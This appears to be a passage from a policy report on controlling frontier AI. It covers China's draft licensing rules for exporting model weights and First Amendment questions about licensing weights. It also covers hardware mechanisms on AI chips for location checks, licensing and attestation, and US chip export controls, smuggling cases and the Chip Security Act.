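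On 16 October the ministry published draft rules. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a company would need a licence to export the weights or core technology of a model that meets any of three conditions:

- It took at least 10^26 FLOP to train. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached this, and the largest are at about 2 × 10^25.
- It has at least 2 trillion weights, as Kimi K3 and three other recent Chinese models do.
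- It ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as overall performance, safety or how much people use it.

A ministry spokesperson said the aim was to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. But none of the conditions directly measures how dangerous a model is. A very popular but harmless model could need a licence, while a small model that was good at designing pathogens might not. Companies could also design models with slightly fewer than 2 trillion weights to stay below the size threshold.

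The draft doesn't ban open releases. Weights that are already public are exempt, and the ministry promises simpler procedures for open-source exports, including automatic licences. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that China has given itself a way to slow or stop exports whenever it chooses, while changing almost nothing for now. Under the draft, foreigners can still use Chinese models as a hosted service, which keeps them dependent on a Chinese supplier. In the meantime, exporters have to register transfers of the listed technologies in advance.

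CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published later in October, treats the draft as a possible turn away from Beijing's long support for open-weight models. That seems fair, as long as the emphasis is on "possible". In August, Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, had similarly predicted that China would let companies publish basic models freely, review the most advanced ones, and keep the most sensitive for use at home. In the short run, the exemption for public weights may lead to more open releases, since ChinaTalk notes that it gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

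### Would an American licence violate the First Amendment?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, and recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections either way.

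The closest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption software, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued because he wanted to publish his. A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for him in 1999, but the full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the court could decide. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

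Weights are harder to classify as speech than source code is, because programmers can read code, but nobody can read billions of numbers and understand an idea from them. But researchers publish weights, much as they publish data, so that others can study and build on them. Even if weights count as speech, the government may be able to regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs.

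A ban on downloading Chinese models may also conflict with Americans' limited right to receive publications from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. It is unclear whether this right would cover model weights.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide quickly, go to court to enforce a refusal, and prove that the law doesn't protect the film. A similar licensing system for model weights would require regulators to present evidence that a particular model was dangerous. That would have been an improvement on the order against Fable 5, which didn't explain the danger, but presenting the evidence would be difficult if it was secret or revealed how to do harm.

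### Between publishing and withholding

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing models in tiers, with each model's openness depending on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. There are at least four ways to put this into practice.

In a staged release, the developer gives access to more people, or publishes more capable versions, as evidence accumulates. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published the smallest version in February and the largest in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Two Brown University researchers had already published their own copy of the largest version in August, so OpenAI's delay had limited effect after that.

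Hosting a model first and publishing it later, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, is a more useful form of staging now. Take the worked example above, in which a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and immediate open release is worth 3. Suppose that waiting lowers the benefit of a harmless model from 10 to 9.5, and that the trial catches a dangerous one with probability d. The expected value is:

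0.9 × 9.5 − 0.1 × [5d + 60(1 − d)] = 2.55 + 5.5d

The trial is better than immediate release if it catches more than about 8% of dangerous models. Permanent hosting is worth 1.2 + 5.5q, so it beats a trial only if it raises the chance of a successful withdrawal by at least about 25 percentage points. A short trial has so little downside that most developers of powerful open models should probably run one, even if it misses some dangers.

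A second option is to delay each release until the model is well behind the best hosted models. By then, hosted models of similar ability will have been in use for months, so their developers will know something about how people misuse them. The leading American companies currently rarely publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. A fixed delay would not be enough on its own, because the best models keep improving and a model a year behind them could still be dangerous. The rule would also need an absolute limit on the capabilities of released models.

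Amodei and the Manhattan Institute both support release after testing. Just Security similarly argues for choosing how to release each model based on its own risks, rather than trying to keep public information from particular countries. This approach addresses the danger directly instead of using size or nationality as a proxy, and it leaves harmless models unrestricted. But it depends on tests, which can't anticipate every way a model might later be improved. Testers could add a safety margin by passing a model only if it would remain below the danger level after some further improvement.

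The fourth option is to give the weights only to approved researchers. Meta tried this with LLaMA in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public message board. Researchers can instead study a model on the developer's own machines, with more access than ordinary customers get. This allows much independent scrutiny while the weights stay with the developer. But it wouldn't have helped Hugging Face in July unless the company had already been approved for access, and it doesn't help a business that wants a model no supplier can take away.

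## How would a control built into an AI chip work?

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights no longer depends on its developer, but still needs chips to run it. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features that report or limit what a chip does. They can be built into the chip, its firmware (the basic software that operates it) or the case around it. Some would help the authorities find chips, some would let owners prove facts about how their chips are used, and a few could disable the chips.

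According to CNAS (2024), similar features already keep unauthorised apps off iPhones and let Google check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Google's feature protects the chips' owner against outsiders, but a control on AI would often have to work against the owner, who has physical access to the chip and can spend months studying it.

Nearly all the proposals rely on digital signatures. A signer uses a private key, which stays secret, to sign messages. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that a message came from the signer and that nobody changed it, but not to forge one. When a chip reports its location or activity, the private key is inside the chip, so an owner who extracted it could fake the reports. When a chip needs permission to run, the authority granting permission has the private key and the chip only checks the signature, so an owner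 who wanted to run the chip without permission would have to defeat the check itself.

### Checking where a chip is

A landmark server, whose location is known, sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number and sends it back. The server checks the signature to confirm that the right chip answered, and measures how long the reply took. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't replay an old answer.

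Signals travel about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so the time sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = round-trip time / 2 × 200 km per millisecond

If the round trip takes 12 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 6 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is within 1,200 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 km away.

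An owner can easily slow the reply down, but that only makes the chip look further away. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that when a reply is too slow to rule out a forbidden place, regulators assume the chip is there. Speeding the reply up is harder, but radio signals cover nearly 300 km in a millisecond, so a cautious inspector would extend the limit in the example to 1,800 km, which still excludes Hainan.

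Several landmarks together can narrow the area. Using typical delays instead of the physical minimum can narrow it further, but is less secure, because an owner with a private direct line can beat the typical delay. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, claims a precision of about 50 miles. Timing alone could guarantee that only if a nearby server received the reply within about 0.8 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign it. The method therefore works well for telling Singapore from China, but less well for a data centre close to the Chinese border.

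Satellite navigation is a poor alternative because its signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, think manufacturers could introduce timing checks through a firmware update in about a year. Engineers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. A year earlier, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that timing checks would take two to four years.

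Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) puts setup and several years of maintenance at less than $1 million, citing the same 2024 study. Even the highest figure is less than a dollar a year for each of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents.

The check works only when a chip is switched on and connected, so it can't detect a diversion during shipping or storage. It also fits poorly with data centres kept offline for security. Avellar and Grunewald suggest adding a physical check, in which the authorities pick serial numbers at random and owners have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or trade office. In one group of 1,056 Nvidia chips, operators already replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults, so removing a few more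 would be a small burden.

Location verification shows where a chip is, but not who is using it or why. It can't halt a training run unless the chip also has a lock that disables it outside permitted locations.

### Giving a chip permission that runs out

Offline licensing would let someone outside the data centre stop a chip. It consists of a licence, a meter and a throttle. The licence is a short signed file that allows one chip to do a fixed amount of work. The owner can carry it to the chip on a memory stick, which is why the scheme is called "offline".

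The chip first checks the signature against a public key that the factory stored in memory nobody can rewrite. It checks that the licence carries the chip's device number, so the owner can't use one licence on many chips. It also compares the licence's serial number with the last one it accepted, so the owner can't use the same licence twice. If the licence passes all three checks, the chip adds the allowance to its meter and counts down as it works. When the meter reaches zero, the throttle slows or stops the chip. In a RAND scheme that Ansari describes, the chip falls to 1% of its normal performance.

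The meter could count several things, including energy, calculations and data moved to memory. O'Gara and colleagues report an argument for counting clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor, because they are simple to count and roughly reflect how much training the chip can do. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second completes about 10^15 cycles in a week, so a one-week licence would allow about that many.

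Expiring licences could halt a run already under way. Suppose the 37,000 chips in the example 10^26 FLOP run all have one-week licences, with renewals spread evenly over the week. If the authority stops renewing them, about 5,300 chips stop on the first day and all of them within seven days. The developer could restart on the remaining chips, but the run would get slower every day. Shorter licences would stop a run faster, but a failure at the licensing office would also shut down harmless work sooner.

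A computer should be able to issue the licences easily, since renewing 15 million of them every week would mean signing only about 25 a second. Protecting the signing key would be much harder, and the whole licensing system would depend on it.

Developers save copies of the weights during training, so if their chips were stopped, they could continue on chips that don't need a licence. Refusing an owner a licence would also stop harmless work on the same chips. But licensing could also affect people running a published model, since they need working chips too.

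The two main options are to run the control in firmware or to build it into the chip's circuitry. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) says a firmware version using a chip's existing security hardware would be the quickest to deploy, but that a sophisticated physical attack on a single weak point might defeat it. The paper proposes the second option. In the version Ansari describes, each of up to 10,000 small blocks controls a piece of essential circuitry and needs its own authorisation. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would take up 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Ansari suspects that protecting the blocks against physical attacks would make them larger.

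### Proving what a chip has been doing

A licence limits how much a chip computes, while attestation provides evidence of what it computed. An H100 already has some of the parts needed. Its identity keys are fixed in the chip at manufacture, it checks at startup that its firmware is genuine, and it can produce a signed report of its state. It also has a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read or change.

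The simplest claim to prove is how much a chip has computed. If all 37,000 chips in the example signed their totals, an inspector could add up the totals and get about 10^26 FLOP. But the sum would cover only the chips that reported, so the inspector would also need a complete list of chips.

Telling training from other work is harder. According to Ansari, software based on signs such as power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy when users cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it on people trying to disguise their work. Even without disguise, false alarms could be a problem. If 100 out of 10,000 jobs were training runs and the software misclassified 5% of jobs of every kind, it would correctly flag 95 training runs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs, so about five out of six alarms would be false.

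Under the most detailed proposals, an inspector would verify how a developer trained a particular model. During training, the developer would regularly save the weights and record which data it trained on next. The inspector could then pick a few stretches of training at random, repeat the calculations and check whether they lead to the next saved weights. Repeating 1% of the example run would occupy about 370 chips for 90 days. The developer may not want to show the inspector its weights, so one suggestion is to repeat the calculations on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Current versions of the method are not provably secure.

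Attestation verifies claims but doesn't stop a forbidden run. Frequent reports could reveal the run before it finished, but someone would have to halt it by other means. Scale has also been an obstacle to attestation. In 2025, the protected mode on Nvidia's chips didn't yet cover jobs spread over several chips, although the company had indicated that its next generation would.

### Limiting the links between chips

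A large training run needs many chips with fast connections between them. One proposal is to set chips into fixed groups, called pods, at the factory. Chips in the same pod could exchange data at full speed, but their links to the outside would be slow. Ansari cites a proposed limit of less than 1 gigabyte a second.

Suppose a pod had to share one such link while training a model with a trillion weights of 2 bytes each. Sending one full set of updates would take about 33 minutes. Conventional training exchanges updates every few seconds, so it would become too slow to be practical. But some newer methods exchange them much less often. INTELLECT-1, a model trained across several continents, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. Its 10 billion weights would take about 20 seconds to send over the same link, so the limit would hardly have slowed its training.

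A fixed pod can prevent a large conventional run from starting, but it cannot halt a smaller one within the pod. It also makes repairs awkward, because chips in big clusters fail regularly and someone has to authorise the replacements. The alternative is an adjustable cap on the number of chips that can connect. Each chip would check the identity of the chips it connects to, and an authority could raise the cap or lower it, which could break up a run in progress.

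O'Gara and colleagues point out that in both designs, a few compromised devices might be enough to connect many pods. By contrast, an owner who wants to fake the locations of 1,000 chips may have to tamper with all of them. Limits on links also do little about published models, since a single eight-chip server can run Kimi K3.

### The flexHEG design

Each mechanism described so far fixes one kind of rule in advance. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general design, flexHEG, whose rules people could change later. This fits the case for option value above, because governments could install the equipment before agreeing on what to restrict.

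A flexHEG device adds two things to a normal AI chip. The first is a guarantee processor, a small computer that sits between the chip and the outside world. It can read the data and instructions going in and out, encrypt them, sign statements about them, and block them if its rules require it. The second is a secure enclosure around the chip, the guarantee processor and their memory. If sensors detect someone breaking in, the device wipes its secret keys, and it could also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses. The sensors and fuses would be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger them remotely.

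*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) describes two ways to use the device. The first is only to verify claims, such as that a model took less than an agreed amount of compute to train, without revealing the exact figure. The second is to enforce rules as well. The device could test a model regularly during training and end the run if the model passed a danger threshold. It could also encrypt finished weights so that only approved devices could run them, which would let a developer's foreign customers run a model privately on their own premises without receiving a file they could copy and publish.

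Changing the rules means updating the firmware. A device would accept an update only if enough of the authorised parties, say five governments out of seven, had signed it. A device that missed its updates for three months, for example, would stop working. This interval could delay a halt. If governments agreed on a new limit the day after an owner updated, the owner could keep the old rules for nearly three months, long enough to finish almost all of the 90-day example run. The parties could choose a shorter interval, but they would have to do so before the emergency.

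A flexHEG device can't determine how people will use its results. Searching software for flaws involves the same computation whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. It is also unclear how much the chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through a second processor. Petrie and colleagues reported in 2024 that work had begun on a demonstration unit costing less than $5,000, but it was not meant to meet the full security requirements. They are confident that some version is feasible, but accept that early versions may have weaker security and simpler rules.

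### How ready are they?

Ansari reviewed published work on 20 mechanisms and rated each as deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. The table shows the ratings for the mechanisms discussed here.

| Mechanism | Finds, verifies or stops? | Could it halt a run under way? | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check by timing | Finds | Only with an added lock | Near-term in software; research needed for strong tamper resistance |
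| Offline licensing | Stops | Yes, when the allowance runs out | Research needed |
| Workload attestation | Verifies | No | Research needed |
| Limits on links, built into chips | Stops | Only with an adjustable cap | Speculative |
| FlexHEG | Verifies, and can also stop | Yes, if its rules provide for it | Research needed |

Most of the mechanisms that Ansari considers deployable now need no special chip. They include cloud billing records, power monitoring, inspections of data centres, export controls and closing cloud accounts. A government can use all of these at home, but a rival state might refuse the access to companies and sites that they require. The features that would help most with a treaty between rivals, such as trustworthy meters and off-switches, are the least developed.

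These ratings are one engineer's judgement of the literature. The engineer, Ansari, took the more cautious view where sources disagreed, and secret work by governments or chipmakers may be further ahead than what has been published. But O'Gara and colleagues also list basic questions about nearly every mechanism, including whether existing security features are strong enough. Their report came out of an August 2024 workshop with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

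### When the attacker owns the chip

O'Gara and colleagues call a device "tamper-proof" only if no relevant attacker could defeat its protection with the skills and money available, though people often use the word for something weaker. A tamper-resistant device is too expensive for some attackers to defeat, but not all. A tamper-evident device, like a medicine bottle with a seal, lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that an attack has happened, but doesn't prevent it.

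No AI chip on sale is tamper-proof. Researchers with physical access have broken commercial secure hardware, including products designed to keep secrets from the machine's own operator. According to Ansari, the H100's security features were meant to protect cloud customers from one another, and RAND found that they don't protect the chip from physical attack. Most research on tampering has dealt with small devices such as bank cards, but an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so a protective enclosure has to let out a lot of heat without giving an attacker a way in.

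Ansari argues that protection can still be useful if it makes cheating cost more than complying. Suppose it cost $1,000 to defeat the controls on each chip. Altering the 37,000 chips in the example would then cost $37 million, far less than the $440 million it would cost to rent them for the run. At $20,000 a chip, it would cost $740 million, more than the rental. A flaw in the firmware would be much worse than a difficult physical attack, because an attacker who found it could use it on every chip at almost no extra cost.

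States could afford to spend more, and for them Ansari recommends tamper evidence combined with inspections, as in nuclear monitoring. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly alters 37,000 of them. An inspector who examines 100 random chips has about a 98% chance of finding at least one altered chip, provided that the owner can't swap chips before the visit. But inspections only deter a government that minds being caught. One that doesn't mind could finish its run before anyone responded. A halt that has to work against such a government needs something closer to tamper-proof hardware, or control over the supply of chips.

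A state could also interfere earlier by hiding a weakness in the chip's design or adding one at the factory, which would affect every chip in a production run. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that no single technique protects well enough against attacks on manufacturing, and recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most critical chips.

### New designs and old chips

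Changes to a chip's design take years to reach data centres. Ansari cites a 2024 estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, and that getting enough of the new chips into use would take another 4 years. If the work had begun when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, the chips would become widespread sometime between late 2031 and spring 2034.

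Firmware updates are faster because they can reach chips that are already installed. They could add location checks, and perhaps a basic form of licensing, to chips with suitable security hardware. But the owner has to install the update and must not be able to go back to the old version. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that H100s appear to have some protection against reinstalling old firmware, but that it is probably not secure enough, so new chips may be needed.

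Owners could also add equipment around existing chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest fitting servers with seals, sensors and cameras, and using the card that connects a server to the network as a makeshift guarantee processor. These measures would suit an owner who wants to prove compliance, such as a company seeking permission to import more chips, but would do little about an owner who refuses to take part.

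The chips already in use will therefore remain a problem for years. Even if every new chip had perfect controls starting tomorrow, the existing stock would be enough for hundreds of runs as large as the one in the example. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips last about three years. That would solve much of the problem fairly soon, but owners could keep their chips longer if unrestricted ones became valuable. Delay also makes the problem larger. If the stock doubled every year, introducing controls two years later would leave four times as many chips without them.

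### The objection that the controls are untested

The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, has made these engineering questions a political dispute. Industry critics object that a mandate would put unproven features into equipment that customers rely on. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that premature controls on chips could reduce performance and weaken trust in American products. Critics also fear that the features would become backdoors.

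Reliability is a reasonable concern for features that can disable a chip. Suppose the tamper sensors on each chip gave one false alarm every hundred years on average. A cluster of 37,000 chips would have 370 false alarms a year, or about one a day. If each alarm destroyed a chip, the cluster would lose 1% of its chips a year, more than twice the 0.45% replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite. Each loss could also interrupt a training run.

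Supporters reply that the bill requires much less than this. The CAIS Action Fund says a software update would be enough, and quotes a clause stating that the bill doesn't require a kill switch or any other feature that hinders how a chip works. Transformer reports that Nvidia says its chips can already collect the timing data. If a chip failed a location check, an investigator would visit the data centre, so the owner would lose some time to an error, but not a cluster.

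The reply is convincing for timing checks, although a prototype doesn't show how often they would give false alarms across millions of chips. The reply doesn't apply to licensing or flexHEG. Ansari advises governments to fund research on undeveloped mechanisms instead of passing laws that assume they work. But companies have little reason to build and test these features without a customer. Petrie and colleagues suggest that governments create demand by requiring tamper protection and attestation in the chips they buy for their own high-security data centres, where failures would affect the government that asked for the features.

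## What have controls on chip sales achieved so far?

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, using licences and lists of banned buyers rather than features inside the chips. This is the longest-running and largest attempt to control AI through chips. The controls have mainly served to protect an American lead, so their record is only indirect evidence about whether governments could use chips to halt dangerous training.

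### Rules and redesigns

The first rules required a licence to sell China any chip that had both very high processing power and very fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as its A100 and H100 but had slower links, so it could sell them without a licence. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the test for link speed and judged chips mainly by their processing power. Nvidia then produced the H20, which had fast links but much less processing power.

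The department measures processing power as total processing performance, or TPP. This is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. By Nvidia's published specifications, the main chips compare as follows:

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Sales to China |
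|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free of the rules until October 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Licence needed from October 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Free of the rules until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Free of the rules until April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Licences available case by case from January 2026 |

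One of the 2023 thresholds was a TPP of 2,400, and the H20's TPP is just below that. The H20 is a poor chip for training, but its memory is faster than the H100's, which makes it good for inference.

These rules did little about chips that reached China through other countries. The Biden administration tried to address this in its last days, issuing the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. The rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system with different tiers of countries, along with new controls on some model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chipmakers and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. The replacement took 18 months.

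### Reversals over the H20 and H200

The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 by requiring a licence, then announced in July that it would grant licences. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. By then Chinese officials were discouraging their own companies from buying the chip.

In December 2025, President Trump loosened the controls much further by saying Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power. A rule in January 2026 let officials consider licences for it and similar chips case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

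By 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that a congressional committee chairman released in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, and both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

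If each chip is about as fast as an H100, the approvals covered enough computing power for about 24 simultaneous runs the size of the 10^26 FLOP example. But none of the chips had shipped by 11 May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. It is unclear whether any shipped in between. According to The Standard, Nvidia said in August that its revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero, so any shipments were probably small.

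China therefore got few of these chips, if any, but American policy doesn't fully explain why. Washington was willing to allow the sales, and Beijing's wish to promote domestic chips is probably part of the reason.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Nobody has a count of the AI chips smuggled into China. The best-known estimate, from a 2025 CNAS report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, is that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand there in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because they extrapolated from public evidence such as press reports of individual deals. In July 2025, the Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and accounts from people involved in the trade to report that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in the three months after the H20 restriction.

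Court cases provide firmer evidence, but only about smuggling that was detected. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case against a network that it said had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Trump said the same day that he would allow H200 sales.

Nvidia long denied that the diversion of its chips was a problem. As late as October 2026, according to Infobae, it called the diversion found by authorities and journalists insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, changed position before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. KIOS's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it".

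Huang blamed a supply chain in which Nvidia's customers sell the chips to their own customers, who then sell them on again. That is a fair description, since Nvidia sells many chips to server makers that may never deal with the final owner. His concession establishes that smuggling happens, but not how much.

### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, shows how long enforcement can take even when investigators have a suspect. Megaspeed was founded in 2023 and became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. With its affiliates, it imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. If each chip cost $35,000, including its share of the server, that would be about 130,000 chips. Nobody has shown publicly how many of these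 chips went on to China.

American authorities opened an investigation in 2024. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Commerce investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and that Nvidia put the company on its own "no sell" list the next month. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Huang told senators Megaspeed had blocked some attempts to inspect shipments. He also said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

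The government took another 17 months to restrict Megaspeed publicly. It acted after the case became a scandal in November 2026, when Huang admitted to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. American officials suspect the executive of spying for China, an accusation Beijing calls groundless. On 23 November, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to sell them anything covered by American export rules, and officials will normally refuse to grant one.

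According to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*, the department cited a "significant risk" that the seven companies were or would become involved in diverting chips, but it named no shipments or recipients. One of the seven, Apex, belongs to Alibaba and had lent money to a Megaspeed subsidiary. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Alibaba denies Apex ever diverted restricted chips and plans to challenge the listing. Megaspeed, which the Justice Department is still investigating, says it obeys the law.

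These were the first additions to the Entity List since October 2025. The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* says the administration had held off listing the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, to avoid worsening relations with Beijing. So part of the delay in enforcement came from policy rather than difficulty finding suspects.

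The listing will make it harder for Megaspeed to buy chips and spare parts, but it won't switch off the chips the company already has or bring back any that have reached China.

### Renting chips abroad

Instead of smuggling advanced AI chips, Chinese companies could rent computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. As the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the October 2023 rules barred exports to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but left unclear whether this covered chips whose computing power such an entity would rent.

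The rule that replaced the diffusion rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and directly covers the renting of computing power. Suppliers need a licence to provide chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or certain other countries, or that have a parent company based there. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

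"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. At 15,800 TPP per chip, that is about 760 H100s, close to the 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites from TechCrunch. On the assumptions used earlier, 750 chips could complete about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, a tenth of the compute used to train the largest released Chinese models. They could also run about eleven copies of the 64-chip setup that Moonshot recommends for serving Kimi K3. So the limit would stop a Chinese company from training a leading model at one rented site, but would still let it run a fair-sized service there.

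A company could try to spread a training run over many sites, but the rule counts linked data centres as one. The company would also need about 50 sites, each just under the limit, to reach the 37,000 chips in the example. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what online shoppers see. That exemption may be reasonable, but a customer could secretly train other models on the same chips.

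The rule separately requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. American companies can still send chips to their own operations in these countries if the exporter files reports. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

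As with the order against Fable 5, the legal basis is uncertain, because the bureau earlier advised that remote use is not an export. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The bureau now says that renting chips to Chinese companies has broken its rules since 2023. A court might uphold the new limits on supplying chips to such data centres but reject the bureau's claim about past rentals.

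Enforcement will depend on data-centre owners learning who controls their customers. Earlier in November, Nvidia told operators that at least 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Under that condition, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could give Chinese customers the use of 49,000, far above the government's new limit.

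### The Chip Security Act

The Megaspeed case also helped a bill that would make it easier to notice missing chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips going to or moving within foreign countries. The mechanism would have to provide reliable evidence of whether someone had diverted the chip, as far as existing techniques make that practicable.

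Commerce could choose timed location checks, but it could also use a mechanism outside the chip. Regular audits of data centres are one option, and Infobae lists sworn statements by companies as another. Infobae also reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in September that checks by signal were the cheapest option. They are also the hardest to evade. Sworn statements are reliable only if the company is honest. Rehman, a blogger who reports having no legal experience, sensibly argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice. An owner who knows the date can move chips back before the inspector arrives.

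The bill would require companies to report when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was in an authorised place, and would give Commerce a year to write the rules. Commerce would also have two years to assess more advanced mechanisms, and could then require them within another two. If the bill became law in December 2026, the basic requirement would be in place by December 2027, but the advanced mechanisms might not be compulsory until the end of 2030, if ever. The original bill of May 2025 gave Commerce only 180 days for the basic requirement.

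The committee's text covers chips when someone exports, re-exports or transfers them, so the requirement would apparently not apply to a chip that is already in a foreign data centre and never changes hands. If a mechanism found a diverted chip, the government could investigate the owner or stop further sales, but the mechanism could not disable the chip.

The industry has been inconsistent about whether the requirements are feasible. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them untested and possibly unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

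The bill is most likely to pass as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always approves. Senate leaders included it and two related bills in a package of amendments in July, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026). One, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the other, the Match Act, would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. By 11 November all three were in the Senate's version of the defence bill, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports, and the White House had commented on them without endorsing them.

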